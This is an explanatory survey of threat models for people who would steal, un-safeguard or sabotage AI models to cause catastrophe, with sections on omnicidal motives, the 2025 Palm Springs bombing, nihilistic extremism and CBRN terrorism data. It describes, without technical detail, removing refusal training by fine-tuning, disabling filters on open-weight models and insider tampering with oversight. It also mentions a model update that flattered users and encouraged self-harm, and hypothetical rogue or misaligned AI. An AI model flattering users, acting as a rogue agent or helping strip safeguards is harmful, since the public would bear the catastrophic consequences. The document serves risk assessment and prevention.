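# Threat models for actors who would disable AI safeguards to cause catastrophe

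## What the threat is

Artificial intelligence (AI) safeguards are measures that stop an AI system from doing serious harm. They include trained refusals, filters, monitoring, access rules and human review. Most research on safeguards assumes that whoever runs the system wants them to work. A smaller body of work, spread across AI safety, computer security and terrorism studies, considers people who would steal a model, strip out its protections or sabotage its supervision to cause mass death.

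Work of this kind starts with a threat model, which is an account of who might attack, what they want, what they can do and how they would get in. The term comes from computer security. A bank that fears a dishonest cashier needs different precautions from a bank that fears armed robbers, even if both stand to lose the same amount. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines threat modelling for AI as finding a system's weak points and anticipating how someone could exploit them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind uses it. Analysts write out the most plausible paths from an AI capability to severe harm, with the expected damage of each, so the developer knows which capabilities to test for.

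### How developers build and guard a model

A modern AI model is a large network of simple computing units. Its weights are the numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the next, and training adjusts them using a very large set of examples. The model's knowledge and trained habits are stored in the weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model and alter it.

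Developers train AI models in stages. The first and most expensive, pre-training, gives the model broad knowledge. Fine-tuning is further training on chosen data. A hospital might use it to make a general model better at reading scans. Refusal training is fine-tuning that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Because the model learns these refusals through training, more training can weaken or erase them.

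Other safeguards are outside the model's weights. Filters check what users send and what the model returns, and block dangerous material. Developers also monitor for signs of malicious use so that they can close accounts. An oversight pipeline supports both, and consists of the data, tests, monitors and human reviews that a developer uses to shape a model and check its behaviour.

The outer layers work only while the developer controls the machines, as with a closed model, which people use through a service that the developer can monitor, restrict or withdraw. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. Bengio and colleagues give good reasons for doing so: outside researchers can study the model, poorer institutions can adapt it without paying hundreds of millions of dollars to train their own, and users can keep sensitive data on their own computers.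 At the start of 2026, they estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent benchmarks.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone with a model's weights can switch off external filters, modify the model and use it where no developer can monitor it. No one can reliably recall the copies. In April 2025 OpenAI reverted an update to its closed model GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that the updated model flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI can't do the same for copies of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when the paper was written.

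### Why a hostile operator is a separate problem

Shah and colleagues sort severe harms partly by who has bad intent. In misuse, a user instructs the system to cause harm against the developer's wishes. In misalignment, the AI system itself knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. They add mistakes, where nobody means harm, and structural risks, which arise from the interaction of many people, organisations and systems. The definitions of misuse and misalignment, and most of the remedies, depend on the developer having acceptable intentions. The developer counters misuse by filtering, monitoring and restricting access, and counters misalignment by supervising training more closely and treating the finished model as an untrusted insider.

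A hostile operator runs a model on machines they control and wants to use it to do harm. A user who tries to jailbreak a chatbot has to get past its safeguards on every attempt, while the company running it can notice, fix the weakness and ban the account. The operator faces only the protections built into the weights, and can work on those in private for as long as patience and money last. Shah and colleagues count model theft among the dangers and recommend strong security for the weights, but most of the measures they propose have to take effect before the operator gets the model. After that, the remaining defences are in the wider world, such as software with fewer vulnerabilities.

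Alignment alone does not remove the threat. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) call an AI system aligned if it tries to do what its designers or users want, whether or not those wants are decent. They consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning future AI that surpasses humans in virtually every cognitive capacity. A misaligned AGI might take power from humanity, while an aligned one would give that power to whoever directed it. They therefore see a tradeoff between reducing the risk of misalignment and reducing the risk of misuse, though its terms depend on circumstances. Some alignment methods need not increase misuse at all, but they judge that many current methods plausibly do.

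*ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) makes a related argument that, whether or not the system escapes control, the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence would confer, along with lower barriers to making dangerous technologies. People who find a rogue machine implausible may therefore dismiss the whole risk too quickly.

One response to this threat is to align models with humane values rather than the user's wishes, so that they refuse to help a murderer. Refusal training is a modest version of this, and it works only as long as the murderer cannot retrain the model. Casper and colleagues judge that enough further training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that protective techniques can at best make this onerous. Such techniques still offer some protection against people with little money or skill. But because safeguards can be undone, alignment protects the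 public only when combined with control over who holds the weights.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also observe that misuse seems to require a fair degree of alignment, since nobody can carry out a plan with a system that ignores instructions. This holds for a would-be dictator, who needs reliable obedience for years, but is weaker for someone with omnicidal intent, the wish to kill all or almost all human beings. That person has no use for a world after the attack and might be content with a system that nobody controls. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (May 2023), Bengio called this the simplest scenario to understand. If a recipe for a rogue AI were discovered and became widely accessible, one or a few genocidal people could build one. Bengio distinguished this from well-meaning engineers building such a system by mistake. Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, add that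 a terrorist could ignore guidance on aligning AI, however good it becomes.

Both of those arguments concern a superintelligence or something near it. A less exotic version of the threat needs only a current model, with its refusals removed, helping someone plan an attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The danger then depends on uplift, which is whatever the AI system adds to a person's ability to do harm beyond what ordinary public sources already offer.

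### Agents and tools

The threat combines a hostile operator with the technology they use. Torres (2016) argues in *Agential Risks* that a technology can cause a catastrophe only if someone or something uses it, on purpose or by accident, which the paper calls an "agent-tool coupling". Torres complained that scholars of existential risk had studied the tools carefully but mentioned the users only in passing, as "terrorists" or "psychopaths".

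The danger a technology poses depends partly on who has it. In a thought experiment, World X has many technologies that could each wipe out a species, but its inhabitants are peaceful, compassionate and almost never violent. World Y has only one such technology, but its inhabitants are warlike. Counting only the technologies would make World X seem more dangerous, but an observer who also considered the inhabitants would expect World Y to destroy itself first.

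The comparison shows that a count of tools can be misleading. It is a less convincing reason to feel safe in world X, because "almost never" leaves exceptions, and a single exception may be enough to end the species where devices capable of doing so are plentiful. Torres addresses this problem with a second thought experiment, in which every citizen of Earth has access to a "doomsday button", and concludes that fewer types of agent would press it deliberately than one might suppose. Torres thinks far more people could cause a disaster by mistake than would ever choose to cause one.

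Torres treats a narrow AI system as a tool, and a system of human-level intelligence or beyond as an agent with its own goals. When the threat comes from a hostile operator, the AI is mostly a tool. Removing its safeguards means it no longer refuses to help someone who already wants to kill.

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, classify catastrophes by the agent alone. They define omnicide as an event that kills all or almost all humans. They call it unintentional if no intent to kill lay behind it, and otherwise classify it by whether a state, an institution, individuals, or an AI system held that intent. An event that fits several categories goes under the first one in that order. If an attacker means to kill only some people and nearly everybody dies, they count the omnicide as intentional, on the model of the legal doctrine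 of transferred intent.

Most of the threat from hostile operators falls under the heading of individuals, which the taxonomy describes as a relatively small group of people with AI assistants. In its illustration, several such groups rehearse a worldwide attack in detailed computer simulations until they have worked out the points where it would normally fail. Some harder cases are settled by the order of the headings. If one person deliberately built a rogue AI of the sort Bengio describes, and the AI then killed everyone, the event would count as omnicide by individuals, because that heading comes before AI. If a company carelessly published a dangerous model and a stranger used it for mass murder, the event would be classified by the stranger's intent. The classification would leave out the company's part, which is a real limitation for anyone interested in prevention. The taxonomy also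 does not estimate how likely each branch is. Its stories illustrate how AI could kill everyone, but their plausibility is weak evidence that such events are probable.

### Four routes

A hostile actor could come to hold a capable model without working safeguards in four main ways.

If a closed model's weights were stolen or leaked, the actor would have a system that its developer never meant to publish. According to Bengio and colleagues, no case had been confirmed and publicly documented as of December 2025, but security at some companies may be too weak to stop sophisticated attackers.

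An actor who removes a model's refusals works on weights they already have. If the model is open-weight, they do not need to break in to get the weights, because the developer has published them.

Sabotage of oversight happens earlier, while the developer still controls the model. Someone corrupts the training or the checks, and the developer then releases a system that is less safe than it appeared in testing. *AI Integrity* (2026) lists terrorist organisations and misaligned AI agents among those who might tamper with a model's training, but notes that terrorist organisations currently lack the resources. An insider, someone who uses legitimate access against their organisation's purpose, would need fewer resources. Kallenborn and Ackerman call the wider class of such acts existential spoilers, meaning attacks that disable a protection against catastrophe while something else causes the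 deaths.

In a reckless release, someone with the authority or ability to publish a dangerous model does so out of ideology, carelessness or malice. That person may never meet whoever uses the model to kill.

The routes often combine. A thief may still have to remove refusals from the stolen model, and one leak can give the model to thousands of people who had no part in the theft.

### Four quantities

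The total danger from these routes depends on how many people attempt them and how often they succeed. Analysts already assess ordinary AI misuse this way. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates the risk of each type of cyberattack from the number of actors who would attempt it, how often they try, the probability that all the steps succeed and the resulting harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out the general procedure. Analysts start with a baseline of attackers who make little or no use of AI, then ask experts how far a given level of AI capability would shift each factor.

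*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) turns uplift into a formula for biological attacks by novices. In simplified form,

uplift = *a* × *D* × (*p*<sub>AI</sub> − *p*<sub>none</sub>),

where *a* is the expected number of attempts, *D* the expected damage from a success, and the two probabilities are the chances that an attempt succeeds with the AI assistant and without it. Both chances depend on how long a person keeps trying. A safeguard that merely slows people down can therefore reduce the risk, because some of them will give up.

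For deliberate catastrophe the corresponding quantities are how many people want it, how many of those are capable, how many of the capable get access to a model without safeguards, and how often they then succeed. The expected number of successes is the product:

*N* × *c* × *a* × *s*,

with *N* the number of people who want it, *c* the capable share of them, *a* (here a share, and not a number of attempts) the part of that group with access, and *s* the rate of success. Take invented figures: 1,000 people, of whom one in 100 is capable, one in ten of those gets access, and one in 100 of those succeeds. The product is 0.01. If AI doubled both the capable share and the rate of success, it would rise to 0.04. Each share has to describe the people left over from the step before, and not the public at large. Should people who want mass death turn out to be less skilled than average, an estimate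 based on average skill would be too high.

The analogy with cybercrime does not extend to how harm is measured. The cyber models express risk as expected economic damage per year, which is sensible for losses that recur. Nobody recovers from an omnicide, so the relevant measure is the probability of getting through a long period without a single successful attempt.

Kallenborn and Ackerman judge existential terrorism by the motivation and capability it requires and by how far it depends on circumstances. A direct attack on humanity would demand extraordinary capability. A spoiler attack might demand little, but would lead to catastrophe only if it struck at exactly the wrong moment. They conclude that the likelihood of terrorists causing existential harm is extremely low, at least in the near to medium term, mainly because capable groups and favourable circumstances are scarce. But they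 consider it almost inevitable that, among some eight billion people, a few will come to see the end of humanity as a solution to their own troubles or a way to fulfil their ambitions.

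## Who would want to cause a catastrophe

According to Torres, a person who would press a doomsday button to end the species must place no value on their own survival after the catastrophe and must want every other human to die. Even suicide bombers usually meet only the first condition, because they accept their own deaths for the sake of a group they expect to live on. The conditions are less strict for someone who wants only to cripple civilisation permanently. That person could hope to survive the collapse, or even try to avoid killing anyone.

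### Motives

*Who would destroy the world?* (Torres, 2016) lists five kinds of agent that might cause an existential catastrophe on purpose. One is machine superintelligence. The other four are human: apocalyptic terrorists, who believe that destroying the world is the way to save it; ecoterrorists who think the biosphere can survive only without people; negative utilitarians, who hold that the aim of morality is to minimise suffering; and idiosyncratic actors, such as school shooters, who want to kill as many people as possible before they die.

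Torres suspects that idiosyncratic actors are the most numerous and offers two cases as models. In 1999 two students at Columbine High School in Colorado murdered 12 students and a teacher. In 2004 Marvin Heemeyer, a Colorado welder angry about a zoning dispute, demolished several buildings with an armoured bulldozer; he was the only person who died. The concern is what such people would do if they hated the whole world and had the means to act on it. Torres thinks the Columbine killers would have destroyed the world, but that is a guess, and their behaviour fits at least as well with wanting people left alive to notice them. They wanted an attack as spectacular as the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, which suggests that they cared what the survivors would think.

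Kallenborn and Ackerman ask the narrower question of what ideology could lead a whole group to want the end of humanity, and find three plausible candidates.

Cathartic utopianism is the belief that a corrupt world has to perish before a better one can begin. It occurs at the extremes of the major religions, in cults, and among some groups that expect salvation from extraterrestrials. Many adherents think a chosen few will survive to rebuild, while others expect all physical life to end and something immortal to remain. Kallenborn and Ackerman see danger only in activist believers, who think they must bring on the cataclysm themselves, because passive believers are generally content to prepare and wait. Their examples include Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, and Heaven's Gate, whose members killed only themselves.

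Extreme environmentalists believe that humanity, or at least civilisation, must end so that other living things can flourish. The Gaia Liberation Front's manifesto describes humankind as a cancer. Pentti Linkola, an influential Finnish activist, said he would willingly die at the press of a button if millions of others would die too. Even this falls short of an intent to kill everyone, since he spoke only of millions.

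The third candidate is strong negative utilitarianism, the view in moral philosophy that only reducing suffering matters. This seems to make painlessly ending all life the best act available. The philosopher R. N. Smart raised this objection to the theory in 1958, describing a "benevolent world-exploder". Kallenborn and Ackerman had seen no violent group or other non-state actor openly adopt this view by 2023, though they see a similar idea in apocalyptic groups that speak of destroying the world to save it.

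### Goals

In *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, Torres (2023) treats why someone wants a catastrophe as largely independent of which catastrophe they want, and distinguishes four goals: killing a large part of the human population, destroying civilisation, triggering global violence or an apocalyptic war, and causing human extinction. A person can have more than one of these goals, but many have a single ultimate aim.

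Kallenborn and Ackerman describe environmentalists who shared a concern for nature but had different goals. The Gaia Liberation Front wanted humanity gone. Ted Kaczynski, the American bomber known as the Unabomber, wanted only the end of industrial civilisation. RISE, a radical environmental group, wanted to kill almost everyone and repopulate the planet with a small group of enlightened survivors. The cult Aum Shinrikyo had a fourth goal, which was to set off an apocalyptic war.

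An actor's goals also limit which attacks it would choose. Kallenborn and Ackerman point out that a group planning to repopulate the Earth has no use for an attack that leaves it uninhabitable. Torres argues that a negative utilitarian would avoid a weapon likely to leave many survivors in misery. An analyst who knows only that a group is "apocalyptic" can therefore predict little about what it would try to do.

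An attacker's goal is a poor guide to how far the damage would spread. Someone who meant to kill half of humanity with something that spreads uncontrollably could kill far more. People can also cause a disaster they never wanted. Torres proposes combining the study of hostile agents with Luke Kemp's idea of "Agents of Doom", meaning those who would bear most responsibility for a global catastrophe, whether or not they wanted one.

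### Why most terrorists do not fit

Most terrorists have goals that require other people to survive. Torres gives the example of the Irish Republican Army, which could not have won Northern Ireland by annihilating humanity. The Islamic State wants Muslim control of the Middle East, which requires both Muslims and the region to survive. Similar reasoning applies to most governments. North Korea's leaders might threaten or even use nuclear weapons, but a war that ruined harvests around the world would undermine their hold on territory.

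Many scholars define terrorism partly as hurting some people to send a message that frightens or persuades others. Kallenborn and Ackerman ask who would hear the message if every human were dead. They think existential terrorism is still possible, because an attacker might address God, nature or some future species. But those audiences are unusual, and a movement that raises money, recruits members and negotiates with governments has little reason to choose them.

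The argument gives strong reason to doubt that a group would seek human extinction, but much weaker reason to doubt that it would seek a large massacre. A group can kill many outsiders and still have supporters and a future. Mass killing is therefore compatible with ordinary political or religious aims, unlike extinction, and a group with such aims could still want an AI model that would help with a weapon. Torres acknowledges that the case of North Korea also depends on its leaders acting rationally. A government could start a global famine without wanting one if it misjudged its enemies.

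### Individuals and groups

A person acting alone doesn't need reasons that would convince anyone else. Kallenborn and Ackerman mention personal trauma that grows into hatred of everyone, delusions of being commanded to end the world, and personal belief systems that seem irrational to outsiders but are internally consistent.

A group has to persuade several people of the same conclusion and keep them persuaded. People join ordinary terrorist groups for many reasons, including family loyalty, romance and thrills, and someone who joined for a brother's sake may go along with a bombing. Kallenborn and Ackerman doubt that any of these motives would lead someone to accept worldwide destruction. That leaves ideology, which they describe as a system of beliefs designed to be shared, and few ideologies lead people to accept that.

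Individuals are more likely than groups to want existential harm, but it is reassuring that they are also less able to cause it. Kallenborn and Ackerman judge that an individual would currently find it much harder than several people working together. This protection is imperfect, since a leader could hide the real aim from most followers. It also depends on attacks continuing to require several people's labour and expertise. If an AI system could supply these, one person who wanted to cause existential harm might be able to do it alone.

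### The Palm Springs bombing

On 17 May 2025 Guy Edward Bartkus, a 25-year-old from Twentynine Palms in California, drove a car bomb to a fertility clinic in Palm Springs and detonated it. The explosion killed Bartkus and injured four other people, all later discharged from hospital, according to The Washington Times (2025). It gutted the clinic and shattered windows blocks away. NBC Palm Springs (2025) put the damage at more than $6 million, and officials quoted in OPB's *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs* (2025) called it possibly the largest bomb scene ever in Southern California. Tucker, Johnson and Durkin Richer (2025), in *The suspect in an attack on a California fertility clinic*, reported that the clinic had no patients that day and that its embryos, kept at another site, were unharmed.

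Bartkus left a website and a half-hour recording that explained the attack. In the recording, Bartkus says "I'm angry that I exist" and adopts the label "pro-mortalist". Promortalism is one of a family of fringe ideas that starts with antinatalism, the view that having children is wrong. According to *Killing for Nothing* (Baumgartner, 2025), efilism, from "life" spelled backwards, extends that view to all sentient beings. Efilists believe that since life involves suffering, it would be better for all of it to cease, and promortalists go further and think that sentient beings should die sooner rather than later, whether or not they choose to. *Murder of the Universe?* (Pozzoli, 2025) defines the terms differently. In its definitions, promortalists favour ceasing to exist but oppose harming others, while efilists want to exterminate all conscious life. Bartkus used the two terms interchangeably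 and hoped to rid the planet of "the disease of life".

The reasoning is close to that of Smart's world-exploder. The case shows that someone could take a moral argument about suffering as a reason to build a bomb. It does not quite overturn Kallenborn and Ackerman's 2023 finding, because Bartkus did not belong to a violent organisation and used a different name for the doctrine. According to Pozzoli, nobody had previously linked efilism to extremist violence.

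Bartkus may not have acted alone. The US Department of Justice's June 2025 press release *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* accused Daniel Park, a 32-year-old from Kent, Washington, of shipping and paying for large quantities of explosive precursors. The two had met in online forums, and Park allegedly spent two weeks at Bartkus's home early in 2025, where they ran "experiments" in a garage. Four days after the bombing, Park flew to Europe. Polish authorities detained and deported him, and the FBI arrested him in New York. Kent Reporter's *Kent man charged in fertility clinic bombing died by suicide* reports that Park died in federal custody on 24 June, before the allegations could be tested at trial.

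The US Department of Justice also cited records from an AI chat application as evidence that Bartkus had researched explosives shortly before Park's visit. The New York Times' *Man Charged With Providing Material Used in Fertility Clinic Bombing* (2025) reported that, according to investigators, both men had consulted a chatbot. Neither account establishes how much the chatbot helped them. Park had allegedly been buying chemicals since October 2022, and a video channel that Pozzoli attributes to Bartkus showed experiments with homemade explosives, so the pair may not have needed AI. Prosecutors did not accuse them of stealing a model or removing its safeguards. The case is evidence that a person who wanted all life to end would turn to an AI system for practical help, but it provides little evidence about whether the help mattered.

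Bartkus wanted to end all life but destroyed only part of a city block. His limited means explain some of that gap, and his choice of target explains more of it. He picked the clinic as a symbol of procreation and said that the aim was "to get people's attention". Pozzoli describes a preoccupation with publicity: Bartkus tried to livestream the explosion, wrote out answers to imagined questions, and copied the format of earlier attackers' manifestos. Although he wanted everyone dead, he was trying to win people over, much as an ordinary terrorist would. Others who want to destroy humanity but lack the means may also settle for trying to persuade people.

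No one knows whether either man would have gone further with better means. The New York Times reported that in April 2025 someone on social media asked Park whether he would press a button that would wipe out a tribe and hasten the extinction of life on Earth, and Park wrote, "Yes." Many people who never hurt anybody give shocking answers to hypothetical questions, but if the charges were true, Park had already sent Bartkus the first shipments by then.

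The Palm Springs bombing would rank as a minor attack by number of deaths, and only the bomber's own words show how much larger the aim was.

### Nihilistic violent extremism

After the bombing, an FBI official said Bartkus had "nihilistic ideations". The bureau had introduced the category of nihilistic violent extremism in court papers that spring. It covers people who commit crimes for political, social or religious goals that come mainly from "a hatred of society at large" and a wish to make society collapse through indiscriminate chaos. The FBI has applied it to several overlapping online networks, including 764, whose members coerce children into harming themselves and producing sexual images; the True Crime Community, which glorifies mass killers; and No Lives Matter, which promotes violence and has neo-Nazi roots.

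Analysts disagree over whether this term refers to a single thing, although it looks like the official name for people who might want a catastrophe.

Just Security's *Nihilistic Violent Extremism* argues that agencies needed a common term because investigators kept meeting young attackers who cared more about violence than about any cause. A preliminary review of federal cases had found more than two dozen arrests in recent years that matched the FBI's description. The article also cites the terrorism scholar Simon Purdue, who argued in 2022 that nihilism makes attackers more dangerous by weakening their instinct for self-preservation. Such people may meet Torres's suicidal condition even if they do not want everyone else dead. The article concedes that the label can hide other motives. The FBI applied it to a Wisconsin teenager whom federal authorities accused of murdering his parents and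 plotting to assassinate Donald Trump, although his stated purpose was to "save the white race".

Clifford (2026), in *‘Nihilistic Violent Extremism’ Isn’t a Thing*, wants to abolish the category of nihilistic violent extremism, first because the phrase contradicts itself. A nihilist thinks nothing has a purpose, while an extremist, by the government's definition, pursues a political or social goal. Clifford also thinks the category lumps together people who share only the websites they use. Members of 764 mostly seek status, sexual gratification and violent entertainment, and some have boasted online about being a terrorist threat comparable to al-Qaeda. Others in the category are neo-Nazis who want society to collapse because they expect white supremacy to follow.

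In Just Security's *Setting the Record Straight on Nihilistic Violence*, analysts at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, say they think nihilistic violence is real and deadly, but they define it by the absence of an ideological motive. They would not count the Palm Springs attack, because Bartkus had a moral theory, chose his target based on it, and called nihilists "sociopathic" in posts believed to be his.

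PERIL, an American research lab that keeps a database of these cases, sorts the rival definitions into four kinds by how they treat ideology. The last column shows how each applies to Bartkus.

| Kind of definition | Treatment of ideology | The Palm Springs bomber |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissive (Clifford) | No separate category exists; people are either ideological extremists or criminals | An ideological extremist |
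| Restrictive (Institute for Strategic Dialogue) | An ideological motive rules a case out | Not nihilistic |
| Conditional (Europol) | Ideology may be present if it is incoherent, a matter of style, or an excuse | Probably not nihilistic, since a fairly consistent belief guided the choice of target |
| Inclusive (FBI) | Ideology is no bar if the person seeks society's collapse | Nihilistic, although extinction goes well beyond collapse |

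The most important disagreement for judging catastrophic risk is about what these people want to happen afterwards. Baumgartner reads No Lives Matter as seeking total annihilation, with no racial state to follow. Clifford reads the same group as neo-Nazis who want collapse as a means to an end, and notes that it broke with 764 in 2024 partly because 764 was not committed enough to neo-Nazism. If Clifford is right, the group needs survivors, so it fails Torres's test, and its name and slogans are a poor guide to its goal.

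The category is so broad that its case numbers are also hard to use. The FBI told Congress in November 2026 that it had more than 1,474 such investigations pending, as IANS's *US* (2026) reported, but it has also cautioned that not everyone in these networks has a nihilistic motive, and that some act for sexual gratification, status or a sense of belonging. New Zealand police had a similar experience with another broad category, "mixed, unclear, unstable" extremism. *Mixed, unclear, unstable extremism* (Tibby, 2026) found no shared motive among the people under that label, who had only contact with extremist communities online in common. More than half of them moved out of the category within twelve months as investigators learned more. That is one police force's experience, but it suggests that an early classification often reflects how little investigators know about someone.

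### Pessimism is not intent

Believing that life is bad, or that it would be better if humanity ended, is not evidence that a person intends to kill anyone. David Benatar, the South African philosopher best known for antinatalism, bases his argument on an asymmetry between pleasure and pain. If a happy person is never born, nobody exists to miss the happiness, but the suffering of a person who is born is a real harm. This argument is about creating people and does not justify killing those who already exist, because they do have something to lose. Benatar told The New York Times that even ending one's own life is a further kind of harm. Most antinatalists explicitly reject violence, according to Truthdig's *A Tale of Two Extinctions*. Gary Mosher, efilism's leading promoter, also distanced the cause from Bartkus, telling the Long Beach Post that "all causes have bad advocates" (*Efilism,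 the ideology behind the Palm Springs bombing, has been spread online*).

Mosher's statement does not fully clear efilism, because Pozzoli found that several prominent figures in the community had excused violence, played it down or openly called for it. But The Independent reported that an efilist forum, which Reddit closed just after the bombing, had more than 12,000 members, and that an antinatalist forum had more than 230,000. If Bartkus and Park both belonged to the efilist forum and it produced no other attackers, an investigator who treated membership as a sign of a plot would be wrong about all but two of its members.

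Some officials have nonetheless begun to treat the outlook as a threat category. *New “Terrorist” Threat* (Boguslaw and Klippenstein, 2026), a fiercely critical newsletter article, published a document from the Minnesota Fusion Center, which shares intelligence among police agencies. The document warns of "Eco-Nihilist/Anti-Human Extremism" and cites Bartkus as its only example of an attacker, but acknowledges that no cohesive, organised movement exists.

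Kallenborn and Ackerman propose that police use knowledge of motives more narrowly, to help decide whose capabilities and behaviour to examine. In the Palm Springs case, if the charges were accurate, the relevant behaviour was buying chemicals for years and experimenting in a garage for two weeks.

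## How common the intent is

Nobody has counted the people who want to kill all of humanity, and the existing estimates rest on judgement or assumption. Terrorism researchers keep databases of attacks and plots involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, which are the closest substitute for a count. Someone who wants to kill a great many people is likely to consider these weapons at some point, so a record of everyone who has tried to use them should give some indication of how many people have that intent.

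### What the databases contain

*Terrorism-Related Chemical, Biological, Radiation, and Nuclear Attacks* (Tin, Granholm and colleagues, 2021) counts 390 attacks with CBRN weapons in the Global Terrorism Database from 1970 to 2018, less than 0.3% of all the terrorist attacks in the database. The attacks killed 930 people and injured 14,167. Of these attacks, 347 were chemical, and they killed 921 people. The 31 biological attacks killed nine people, the 12 radiological attacks killed nobody, and there were no nuclear attacks.

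The National Consortium for the Study of Terrorism and Responses to Terrorism (START), at the University of Maryland, keeps a separate database for these weapons. *Pick Your POICN* (Binder and Ackerman, 2019) introduced it with 517 events from 1990 to 2017. *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) describes a newer release with 593 events up to 2024. Only 284 of those were attacks or attempts. In the rest, someone planned an attack or looked for materials, then gave up or was stopped by the police.

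| Database | Years | Attacks and attempts | Plots that stopped earlier | Known deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Terrorism Database (Tin and colleagues) | 1970–2018 | 390 | Not included | 930 |
| START, ideological events (Binder) | 1990–2024 | 284 | 309 | 546 |
| START, criminal events (Binder) | Mainly 2014–2023 | 48 | 23 | 64 |

The totals differ mostly because the researchers covered different periods and counted different kinds of cases. The Global Terrorism Database goes back twenty years further, but Tin and colleagues left out ambiguous cases. START includes plots, and its main database excludes crimes with no ideological motive, such as poisoning a business rival's customers. Binder's team has started a second, experimental database for those crimes.

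Death tolls can differ even between releases of the same database. An earlier release of the START data, ending in 2020, recorded 980 deaths in 565 events, with 965 deaths in events involving chemical agents and 19 in events involving biological agents. Binder's later and longer release has only 546 deaths. This is probably because Binder counts only people killed by the chemical or biological agent, while the older total covers everyone who died in the same events, including from bombs and bullets.

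START relies entirely on public sources, so the data also reflect which governments disclose events. The United States accounts for 21% of the events and 35% of the named perpetrators, and Binder thinks the openness of American courts is a likelier reason than an unusual number of American perpetrators. In 1998 the Chinese government reported 22 events by a single group, which produced a peak in the worldwide figures. China has reported only two other events in 35 years.

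Subject to those cautions, ideological CBRN events have generally become less frequent since about 2000, and no year after 2017 has had more than ten. Every recorded attempt at a biological attack since 2011 has used a toxin, a poison that a living thing produces. Toxins don't spread from person to person, so for more than a decade the public record has contained no attempt to use the kind of weapon that could in principle reach everyone.

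### Counting weapons and counting wishes

Most people who have used CBRN weapons had goals that required some people to survive. At least 122 of the 284 attacks in START's data took place during insurgencies, in countries such as Iraq, Afghanistan and Sri Lanka. An insurgent who uses a chemical against government troops wants the territory those troops hold. Anti-abortion activists carried out another 22 attacks, and their grievance was against clinics.

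The ideological labels closest to a wish for the end of the world are "cult", with 44 events, and "environment", with two. Together they make up under 8% of the events in the database, and even that overstates how common omnicidal intent is. Many cults have no such aim, and the first of the database's three big surges of attacks, in the early 1990s, came from a single organisation, Aum Shinrikyo. The other two came from al-Qaeda in Iraq and its successor, the Islamic State.

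The count is also too low because it leaves out people who wanted everyone dead but used other kinds of weapons. The Palm Springs attack would not qualify because Bartkus built an ordinary bomb, although his wish for extinction was clearer than that of almost anyone in the database.

Killers with private motives are missing from the main database too. START keeps a third database, which lists 541 named individuals and goes back to 1932. Criminals are the largest group, with 178, ahead of Islamists with 168. Twelve individuals carried out plots that killed five or more people, 203 in all, and all twelve had criminal motives. Torres suspected that the largest group of people who would destroy the world is idiosyncratic individuals with no movement behind them. If so, a researcher who searches only the ideological cases will miss that group.

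### Evidence that it is rare

The historical record is still some evidence that this intent is rare. Groups with world-ending aims have had decades to form, recruit and be noticed, and few have. Kallenborn and Ackerman call them a small and distinct subset of terrorists. They give only five main examples, including Aum Shinrikyo and the Covenant, the Sword and the Arm of the Lord, an American far-right Christian group. The examples are illustrations rather than a survey, but five is a small number for half a century. The need for a shared ideology would explain why such groups are rare.

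Terrorism of any kind is uncommon relative to population. *How big are risks from non-state actors?* (rosehadshar, 2022) calculates attacks per person using the Global Terrorism Database. Between 2010 and 2019, the world averaged about 10,600 attacks a year, or 1.45 per million people. In Western countries the rate was 0.3 per million. Most of these attacks killed nobody, and the post concludes that the rate of attacks with omnicidal intent must be far lower.

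A more ambitious approach extrapolates from the sizes of past attacks. *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* describes an earlier analysis that expressed the deaths in past terrorist attacks as a fraction of the world's population and fitted 111 types of statistical distribution to them. Each fitted distribution gives a probability for attacks larger than any yet seen, including one that kills everyone. The estimated annual probabilities of extinction were astronomically low.

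That answer holds only if future attacks come from the same process as past ones. The same method applied to deaths from explosions up to 1944 would have ruled out Hiroshima. ÓhÉigeartaigh points out in *Extinction of the human species* that anything capable of causing extinction must have been either very improbable historically or unprecedented, which leaves any estimate deeply uncertain. The extrapolation is good evidence that terrorists using familiar weapons will not end humanity, which few people feared, but it is little help in estimating how many would try if the weapons changed.

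### How intent could escape the record

The world has about eight billion people. If one in a billion wants everyone dead, there are eight such people; if one in a million does, there are 8,000. Kallenborn and Ackerman's argument from population size makes it almost certain that somebody has this wish, but it gives no reason to prefer one figure over the other.

Most people who would like humanity to end but have no idea how to bring that about would leave no trace, because they have no reason to buy anything, recruit anyone or break any law. Police and researchers learn about intent when someone acts on it, and people usually don't act on an aim they see no way to achieve.

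Others may scale down to conventional attacks. START knows of 32 CBRN plots that the plotters themselves abandoned, and in 12 of those cases they went on to plan a conventional attack. In Sydney in 2017, a cell directed by the Islamic State dropped a chemical plot, tried and failed to put a bomb on an aircraft, and then returned to the chemical plot before the authorities stopped it. Had the bomb worked, the case might have been recorded only as an aircraft bombing. Binder thinks it is possible, though unproven, that many successful conventional attackers first looked into something worse. These plotters were choosing between weapons, and there is no sign that they hoped to kill everyone. But anyone with a larger ambition would face the same practical obstacles, and could be missing from the CBRN data for the same reason.

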